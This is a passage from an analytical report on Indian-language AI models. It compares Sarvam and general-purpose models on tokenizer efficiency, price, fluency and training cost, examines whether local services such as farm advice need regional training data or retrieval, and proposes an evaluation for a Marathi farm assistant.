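General-purpose models differ far more from each other in token use than the best of them differs from Sarvam-30B. Llama 3.1 uses almost five times as many tokens as Sarvam-30B on average, but Gemma 3 uses only about a quarter more, and nearly all of the excess is in a few languages such as Odia and Punjabi. In English and five Indian languages, including Hindi and Tamil, the Gemma and Sarvam figures agree to two decimal places. Either the two vocabularies share a base or the table contains a copying error.

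Using vocabulary space for Indian scripts leaves less for other text. Indian scripts take up 73% of Sarvam-1's vocabulary, and the model uses 16% more tokens than Shravan's tokenizer for English and 26–33% more for code and mathematics. Sarvam-30B has a much larger vocabulary and matches the others in English but still uses 13–21% more tokens for code and mathematics.

A developer can also extend the tokenizer of an existing general-purpose model. Gnani.AI added 32,000 tokens to Nemotron's, which cut its average across eight Indian languages from 3.55 tokens per word to 2.18. But Raj and colleagues found that the same text took 1.84 times as many tokens when respelled in Latin letters, and 2.58 times as many for Tamil. Savings measured on native script therefore overstate what a chat service would save if its users type in Latin letters.

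### Context, speed and price

Sarvam-105B can handle 128,000 tokens at once, a limit called its context window. At 1.97 tokens per word, that is about 65,000 words of Odia. The same window would hold about 26,500 words with Gemma 3's tokenizer and about 7,000 with Sarvam-M's. Writing speed changes in the same proportion, because a model generates one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, a model would write 51 Odia words per second with Sarvam-30B's tokenizer and 21 with Gemma 3's.

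Providers also charge by the token:

cost = tokens per word × (words in × input price + words out × output price)

Sarvam AI hosts both Sarvam-105B and Gemma 4 31B. Its *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits* lists Sarvam-105B at 10 rupees per million input tokens and 25 per million output tokens, and Gemma 4 31B at 35 and 90. A helpline handling 10,000 requests, each with 200 words of input and 100 of output, would process 2 million words of input and 1 million of output. Shravan did not test the tokenizers of these two models, so the table uses his figures for Sarvam-30B and Gemma 3.

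| Language | Sarvam-105B | Gemma 4 31B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | ₹63 | ₹222 | 3.6 |
| Odia | ₹89 | ₹773 | 8.7 |

For Sarvam-105B in Hindi, for example, the sum is 1.39 × (2 × 10 + 1 × 25) = 62.6 rupees. Both models need 1.39 tokens per word in Hindi, so the saving comes entirely from the price per token. In Odia, the tokenizer multiplies the saving by about 2.5.

Several things could shrink these savings. Sarvam-105B writes out its reasoning by default, and the company bills that text as output. With about 640 tokens of reasoning before each Hindi answer, it would cost as much as Gemma 4 without reasoning. Customers can turn reasoning off, but the model then does somewhat worse on difficult tasks. Sarvam-105B's price is also introductory and expires at the end of 2026, and Sarvam AI sets the price of Gemma 4 on its own service. On the same list, GLM-5.3 Flash, a Chinese general-purpose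 model, costs 13.5 rupees for input and 45 for output. For this mix, it would be only 1.6 times as expensive as Sarvam-105B if the two tokenizers were equally efficient.

Faisal reports that Sarvam AI cut its blended price by two-thirds, to 13.75 rupees per million tokens. That figure matches a mix of three input tokens to one output token, at 10 rupees per million for input and 25 for output. But an earlier Sarvam AI price list has 4 rupees for input and 16 for output, or 7 rupees on the same mix. The current price is almost double that, so the company presumably measured its cut from a different price.

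### Fluency, mixed language and speech

The best-known result for fluency is Sarvam-105B's 90% win rate in Indian languages. Agarwal and Jain list the test as a human-preference evaluation, but Sarvam AI says the judge was Gemini 3, as it was for Sarvam-30B. The company wrote each prompt in both native script and Latin letters, so the test covers informal spelling. It also gave the judge English reference answers, written by Claude Opus 4, to help it assess usefulness. The result shows that another language model preferred Sarvam-105B's answers, and Indian readers might not agree. Gnani.AI has the same problem. It trained a judge on about 98,000 pairs of answers in four Indian languages, but a model supplied the preferences, and Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they have not checked the judge against human preferences.

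Translation scores offer some evidence that doesn't depend on a judge, since software can measure how closely a model's text overlaps with a reference translation. In 2024 Sarvam AI compared the 2-billion-parameter Sarvam-1 with Llama 3.1 8B on translation from English. Sarvam-1 scored higher in nine of ten languages, by nearly 14 points in Telugu (45.8 against 32.1). It scored 7 points lower in Hindi, the only one of the ten that Llama 3.1 officially supports. A small model trained on plenty of Telugu can evidently write it better than a larger one trained on little, though this comparison doesn't show whether that still holds against Gemma 4.

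The evidence on mixed language and speech mostly describes design. Sarvam AI says it trained Sarvam-105B extensively on Indian languages written in Latin letters and on sentences that mix English with an Indian language. It also offers a conversational version for voice agents, which is tuned for colloquial replies, never writes out its reasoning, and has a context window a quarter of the usual size. The documentation has no separate scores for mixed-language input or for the conversational version.

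Large organisations use Sarvam's systems. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* that they run voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity programme, and that the insurer SBI Life is introducing them for 80 million customers. These contracts suggest that the quality is acceptable, though price and hosting may have mattered just as much.

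### What it costs to build a model

Soket AI used about 794,000 GPU-hours for the final training run of EKA-1, or about 37 days of continuous work on a cluster of 896 Nvidia H100 processors. Gnani.AI recorded about 53,000 GPU-hours for adapting Nemotron, on the newer H200. Adaptation took roughly a fifteenth of the computing time because NVIDIA had already done the original training. Both totals leave out failed runs and experiments.

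Sarvam AI's bill is less clear. Faisal reports that the government subsidized Sarvam AI's use of 4,096 H100 processors by 98.68 crore (987 million) rupees. Co-founder Pratyush Kumar describes the subsidy as a 40% discount. If it covered exactly 40% of the bill, the full price would have been about 2.5 billion rupees, and the company would have paid about 1.5 billion.

Preparing data adds to the work of training a model. Soket AI assembled a corpus of 13 trillion tokens in 39 human languages and 100 programming languages, used half that amount in pretraining, and trained more than 200 trial tokenizers before choosing one. Gnani.AI's total excludes the computing time it spent translating text.

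General-purpose models keep improving, and their developers can spread the cost over users worldwide. Sarvam AI's revenue in the 2025–26 financial year was 45.1 crore rupees, according to Dhruvaraj. Indian consumers spent about 62.2 crore rupees on the Claude app alone between April and June 2026. An Indian developer that trains from scratch has to repeat much of the expense for every new generation or fall behind, but one that adapts open models can start from the latest ones, as long as foreign companies keep releasing them.

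### Cheap but weak?

The headline of Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) also calls it the weakest, and the article counts only two Indian-built models among 257 on sale. The claim about price fits Sarvam AI's price list, where Sarvam-105B is the cheapest model that generates text. Sarvam-105B is far behind the leading models, but it matched general-purpose models of similar size from the year before, so "weakest" is too harsh.

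Sarvam AI's reply is about both price and control. In July it announced a model with over a trillion parameters. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company plans to sell it at a fifth of its global rivals' prices. Co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned in November that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", and Kumar argues that many Indian businesses need their data to stay in the country and need fast responses that global providers don't always offer.

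Local hosting, however, does not require an Indian-built model. Sarvam AI's own Token Factory, launched in November 2026, runs models from Google, DeepSeek and other foreign developers on processors in India, so a bank can use Gemma 4 and still keep its customers' data in the country. Critics complained that a company chosen to build Indian models was now selling foreign ones, and Kumar answered that the two businesses do not conflict. But training its own model lets Sarvam AI choose the text and vocabulary, and keep improving the model even if foreign companies stop publishing theirs.

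## Does local deployment require regional training data?

Indian developers and officials often argue that a service for people in India needs a model trained on Indian data. The argument has four premises:

1. People in a region ask many questions whose answers depend on local facts.
2. General-purpose models get many of these questions wrong.
3. Regional training data reduces the errors.
4. No cheaper remedy works as well.

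If all four are true, a deployed system should use a model trained on regional data, but that doesn't mean a regional developer has to train the model.

*Inspect India Evals*, from India's IT ministry, makes the argument most directly, concluding that "specific Indic fine-tuning is required". Pundalik and colleagues at BharatGen go further, arguing that models need Indian text in pretraining because later tuning is too superficial to make up for its absence. They estimate that Indian languages make up 0.01% of the training data of models like Meta's Llama, although India has nearly 18% of the world's people. The 0.01% figure excludes English text about India. Sarvam AI's case is more commercial. According to Dhruvaraj, the company treats local adaptation and hosting in India as part of its product.

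### What people in India ask

Evidence on the first premise is limited for general chatbots. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* covers the country's most popular chatbot, and Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) summarises the figures. About 35% of messages are requests for practical guidance, 20% are requests for general information and 20% involve writing. Coding questions are nearly three times as common as the global median, and education questions nearly twice as common.

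These categories don't separate local questions from global ones. A question about a school syllabus might have something to do with India, but a request for help with a computer program doesn't. So the figures can't show whether local questions reach 23% of the total, the break-even share for the largest Basque model.

Farmers' questions are much more likely to be local. ISDM's *Ask, and they receive* describes FarmerChat, an assistant from the non-profit Digital Green that has over 160,000 users in India. About 30% of the questions it receives concern pests and diseases, 15% seeds and 10% fertilisers, and farmers also ask about loans and subsidies. *Agribot* (2025) found that cereals, especially rice, were the most common subject of the farmers' queries it analysed, and that 54% of the queries concerned the kharif (monsoon) season. Good answers to such questions often depend on the local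 soil, planting calendar and approved pesticides.

Demand for such services is large. The government's Kisan e-Mitra chatbot had answered more than 9.3 million farmers' queries by December 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau.

*Inspect India Evals* asserts, without giving counts, that patients already ask chatbots health questions in Tamil, Kannada and other languages, and that legal-aid chatbots mostly handle constitutional rights and similar subjects. Most legal questions do depend on Indian law, but health questions are more mixed. Dengue has the same symptoms in most countries, while the rules of Ayushman Bharat, a public health scheme, are specific to India.

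### Which errors do harm

A chatbot that doesn't know about Goura geet does little harm, but a farmer given the wrong pesticide dose can lose the whole crop, as Babu and Ramadugo (2026) point out in *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services*. Small local facts can matter too. The bigha, a unit of land, is nearly half an acre in Uttar Pradesh but only 0.33 acres in Assam (AgFunderNews, *AI in India*). A model that used the Uttar Pradesh figure for a farmer in Assam could recommend about 50% too much fertiliser.

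Most tests of knowledge about India don't distinguish the facts a local deployment needs from trivia. *Inspect India Evals* includes questions on crop insurance and welfare schemes, but it gave each model only five questions on Indian knowledge. Another module tests whether models explain services such as Aadhaar properly while refusing to help with fraud. Sarvam-M handled all five prompts in that module correctly, and so did the general-purpose Gemma 2 27B.

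The best evidence on useful facts comes from farmers' questions in Bihar. In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) had four agricultural experts correct a chatbot's answers. A language model then split the corrected answers into single facts, each with the dose, timing or method a farmer would need. Recall is the share of the experts' facts in a model's answer, and precision is the share of the model's facts in the experts' answer.

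GPT-4o had a recall of 28.5%, so it left out most of what the experts considered necessary. Low recall doesn't show that its advice was false. Its precision was also low, at 64.9%, but some of the statements counted against it may be true ones that the experts didn't mention.

How often a model contradicts experts is a better measure of harm. On 200 pesticide questions, the untuned models contradicted the experts about 3% of the time, and each system recommended more than double the correct dose at most twice. The most common fault was vague or incomplete advice. Still, at a 3% rate, a service that received 8,000 questions a day, 30% of them about pests, would give about 70 answers a day on pests that contradicted expert advice.

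### Tuning a general model on facts from Bihar

Singh and colleagues then tested the third premise by using LoRA to tune general-purpose models on the experts' facts. They held out 1,197 questions for testing. The table includes versions tuned on larger collections that mixed expert-checked answers with synthetic ones.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, untuned | 26.2 | 64.3 |
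| GPT-4o Mini, 12,000 expert-checked answers | 50.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini, 62,000 mixed answers | 23.6 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini, 130,000 mixed answers | 43.8 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, untuned | 13.4 | 94.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, 12,000 expert-checked answers | 15.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, untuned | 42.1 | 56.2 |

Tuning on the expert-checked answers nearly doubled GPT-4o Mini's recall. Agricultural experts preferred the tuned model's answers in 203 of 308 blind comparisons. Contradictions on the pesticide questions fell to 1.4%, but that was a drop from about six answers to three, which could easily be chance.

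These results support the third premise, with some qualifications. The same reviewers produced the training answers and the test answers, so GPT-4o Mini may partly have learned which details they prefer. Singh and colleagues also suspect that tuning brought out some knowledge the model already had. Local data did not always help, since the version tuned on 62,000 mixed answers recalled less than the untuned model.

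The results also weaken the case for a separate regional model. Tuning on about 12,000 expert-checked answers about Bihar was enough to improve GPT-4o Mini, an American general-purpose model. Gemini 1.5 Pro, without tuning, exceeded the untuned GPT-4o Mini's recall by about two-thirds as much as the tuned version did.

### Supplying local documents instead

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and supply local facts in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, usually shortened to retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The developer can correct a fact by editing the documents, without retraining the model.

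*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm-advice systems operating in Kenya and Bihar that mostly work this way. In the paper's example, a Kenyan farmer phones to ask in Swahili when she should plant beans. Software transcribes her question, translates it into English and fetches a weather forecast. The language model finds the relevant planting advice in the document collection and writes a reply, which other software translates and reads aloud. She hears it five to eight seconds after asking.

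In a survey of more than 800 farmers, users were more willing to recommend these services than is typical for digital farm services in either place. But about 30% of them had a university or similar qualification, so they weren't typical smallholders. Satisfied users can also still receive wrong advice.

Recent experiments show where retrieval in Indian languages can fail, but they don't settle how it compares with regional training. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) tested farm advice in Bengali, using 284 authoritative documents and 1,000 questions that varied in script and formality. It compared five retrieval designs and six embedding models, which convert text into numbers so that software can match passages by meaning. Average scores hid failures on particular kinds of question, so a system that looks reliable overall could still fail farmers who phrase their questions in a particular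 way.

*IndicRAGSuite* (Prasanjith, More and colleagues, 2025) includes a test built from 1,000 English queries that people translated into 13 Indian languages. The test measures how well software finds passages in those languages, but not whether the passages contain the local facts that Indian users need.

*Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (Vijayvargia, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Krishi Sathi, a Hindi and English farm chatbot, answered 97.53% of queries accurately. The chatbot combines retrieval with a tuned model and follow-up questions, so the figure can't show how much retrieval contributed. The reported completion rate is also 97.53%, so the team may have counted finished conversations as accurate ones.

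Singh and colleagues did not compare tuning with retrieval, so the fourth premise still needs a direct test. They call that comparison important future work. They expect retrieval to suit places with a well-maintained document collection, and tuning to suit stable facts and areas with poor connections.

Retrieval also requires local data, but in a different part of the system. Collis and colleagues found that collecting, checking and updating the documents took a lot of work. Babu and Ramadugo describe Farm Vaidya, a startup that built a voice assistant for Telugu-speaking farmers. The startup restricted the assistant's sources to verified university and government advice, but open speech-recognition software had error rates of 50% or more with dialects and farm noise. If the software gets the name of a pest wrong, the assistant will search for the wrong documents, no matter how many facts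 the language model has learned. Staff went from village to village and recorded over 5,000 local terms that no dataset contained.

### Facts that change

Some questions need retrieval whichever model a developer uses. For example, the minimum support price, at which the government promises to buy a particular crop, changes from year to year. A model can learn only the prices announced before its training data ends, which for Gemma 4 was January 2025, and an Indian-built model has the same limitation. Training it on more price notices could make mistakes more likely, because it would see many old prices in nearly identical sentences.

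Market prices and weather forecasts change too quickly for retraining to keep up. Bharat-VISTAAR, a national farm-advice platform, therefore takes forecasts from the weather department and prices from Agmarknet, an official price service, according to Agri Times' *AI revolution for farmers begins with Bharat Vistaar*. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) adds that the platform's advice takes account of each farmer's location, crops and land records. A training corpus could not supply those details for a new user.

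The model still has to read what the software retrieves. It can pick the wrong year or crop from a table of prices, and it is more likely to misread a Marathi notice if its Marathi is weak. Better language training can help it avoid these mistakes, even though the training doesn't supply the price.

### Web search and stronger models

Web search is a form of retrieval that doesn't require a developer to assemble documents. *LoFTI*, by Simon, Mondal and colleagues (2024), shows how much web search helped models adapt information to Indian places. Each model received a factual description of something outside India and had to write a matching description for a given Indian location. For the Statue of Liberty and the state of Gujarat, a good answer would describe the Statue of Unity. The test has 1,100 such pairs, and the target location is all of India, a state or a city.

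The task is difficult. When the researchers asked for a Maharashtrian counterpart to the Japanese manga artist Masashi Kishimoto, the open model Mixtral made up a cartoonist and a comic series. GPT-4 chose Anant Pai, who created a real Indian comic series.

The researchers gave Mixtral evidence from Bing and had it edit its draft in one version and write a new text in the other. Human judges counted an answer as correct only if the counterpart was suitable and every detail was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a sample of 250 tasks.

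| System | All | India | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 35 | 38 | 44 | 20 |
| Mixtral, edited with web evidence | 48 | 60 | 49 | 31 |
| Mixtral, rewritten with web evidence | 51 | 61 | 53 | 34 |
| GPT-4, without search | 63 | 63 | 66 | 58 |

Web evidence helped Mixtral at every level, but the model still got only about a third of the city tasks right. Search can't find a fact that nobody has put online, so it has some of the same gaps as web-based training data. GPT-4 did better without any search, and its largest advantage was on cities. Here, switching to a stronger general-purpose model helped more than adding search to a weaker one.

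These models are old, and a current system would normally combine a stronger model with search. Still, the finding by Jain and colleagues that Gemma 4 31B outperformed Sarvam-30B also suggests that a stronger general-purpose model can make up for a lack of regional focus, at least on reasonably well-documented facts.

### Who should train on the data

The evidence supports using regional data at some stage of training, since doing so improved answers to local questions in both the Basque and Bihar experiments. The case for having a regional developer build the model also depends on general-purpose developers being unable or unwilling to use the same data.

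In many cases, developers can use existing regional data. Pundalik and colleagues took their Hindi text from scanned books, government-funded translations and web collections, including Sangraha. NVIDIA, an American company, has also trained models on Sangraha. Digital Green has published its expert-checked answers to farming questions, so any developer can download them.

Other material is harder to get. A library may hold the only copies of a regional newspaper, and a publisher may license its textbooks to one company and refuse another. Farm Vaidya spent months in the field collecting its recordings and local terms, and it has little commercial reason to give them to competitors. Indian developers may have a better idea of which archives exist and whom to ask, but being Indian does not give them the right to use the text.

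Commercial incentives also vary by language. Dhruvaraj cites estimates that ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India by May 2026 and Google's Gemini had 229 million. Both companies therefore have a strong reason to handle Hindi well. But Indian consumers spent about 1.13 billion rupees on ChatGPT between April and June, or about 3.4 rupees per monthly user. At that rate, a language with a few million speakers, such as Dogri, would bring in very little, so public money may be needed to collect its text.

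Agarwal and Jain report that the IndiaAI Mission's 2025 call for proposals explicitly favours models trained on Indian datasets. If the aim is more accurate answers, the government could instead require the developers it funds to publish the text they collect, where copyright allows. Models that hundreds of millions of Indians already use could then benefit too.

### Reasons other than accuracy

A country that can train its own models has more control over what goes into them and depends less on foreign suppliers. These are some of the best reasons for building models in India, regardless of which model recalls more facts. A foreign company can withdraw an online service but not a model that people have already downloaded. That model will gradually go out of date, though, and someone in India will then need the skills to update or replace it.

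The IndiaAI Mission pursues these aims by supporting 12 organisations and consortia, including Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Soket AI, Gnani.AI and developers of scientific and video models. In August 2026 Agarwal and Jain found no test results for nine of the 12 in the areas they surveyed. They rightly warn that missing results don't prove a lack of ability. Soket AI's report on EKA-1, for example, contains scores. One of the 12, Avataar AI, adapted its video model from a Chinese one, so the programme doesn't always pay for training from scratch.

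Privacy depends more on where a model runs and who can see the data than on who trained it. When Sarvam AI launched its Token Factory on 16 November 2026, six of the eight models it offered were Chinese and only one was Sarvam's own. Bordoloi (2026) defends this in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* as a practical way to pay for research, since the Chinese models are cheap, capable and legal to redistribute. He concedes that public money now subsidises processors that mainly run Chinese models, and acknowledges concerns about data security.

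Hosting a Chinese model in India gives customers no say over what its developer put into the training data. A government that wants that say could reasonably fund an Indian model even if the model recalls fewer facts, but it shouldn't present the spending as the cheapest way to get accurate answers.

### Choosing a model for a Marathi farm assistant

Farmers in Maharashtra can speak or type questions in Marathi to MahaVISTAAR, the state's farm assistant. According to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026), the assistant searches sources such as research institutes and the agriculture department and shows farmers where its answers come from. People downloaded it more than 3 million times in a few months.

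IIIT Bangalore's *Annexure 14*, part of a July 2025 tender, describes how the system worked at that stage. Bhashini, a government platform, handled translation, and Llama, a general-purpose model, worked with the search tools and outside data. The first uses were weather, market prices, farming guidance from universities, warehouse space and equipment hire. All except the farming guidance involve facts that change often. The design lets the operators switch to models from OpenAI or Google, or to one they host themselves, so they could test whether an Indian-built model would do better.

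The test questions should come from the service's own records. A random sample would show what farmers usually ask, but it could contain few questions about pesticides or rare crops, so the operators should add more. On FarmerChat, about 20% of question types account for 70% of the volume, so a modest sample can cover the common ones. The sample should include questions from every growing season and in the main dialects, and use the original voice recordings as well as typed questions. Local experts should write the reference answers and date any that involve a price or a rule.

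The main comparison needs three models, each tested with and without retrieval:

| Model | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | A | B |
| Sarvam-105B | C | D |
| Gemma 4 31B, tuned on Marathi farm answers | E | F |

Every model should receive the same questions, and B, D and F should use the same document collection. Comparing A with C shows which model recalls more without documents, but the comparison between B and D matters more because farmers would use the version with documents. Comparing B with F shows whether tuning improves the answers once the documents are available. The operators should also run each model with the correct passage in the prompt, to separate errors in finding a document from errors in interpreting it.

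A single accuracy score would hide the most important differences. The experts should separately count dangerous advice, such as recommending a banned pesticide or more than double the correct dose. They should also count outdated prices, advice for the wrong district and missing details that a farmer would need. Replies in the wrong language and misheard questions need their own counts, because more knowledge of farming wouldn't fix them.

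Dangerous errors are rare, so this part of the test has to be large. The approximate number of questions each system needs is:

*n* = 7.84 × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) ÷ ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two systems' error rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual significance level. Detecting the difference between the contradiction rates in Bihar, 3.2% and 1.4%, would take about 1,100 pesticide questions per system, compared with the 200 that Singh and colleagues used.

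If B and D make about equally few dangerous errors, the state can choose between them on price, speed and control. If D makes clearly fewer, the state has a good reason to use the Indian-built model. If F does best, that would be a reason to pay experts to write more Marathi answers. But if most failures begin with misheard questions, recordings of Marathi-speaking farmers would help more than any change of language model.
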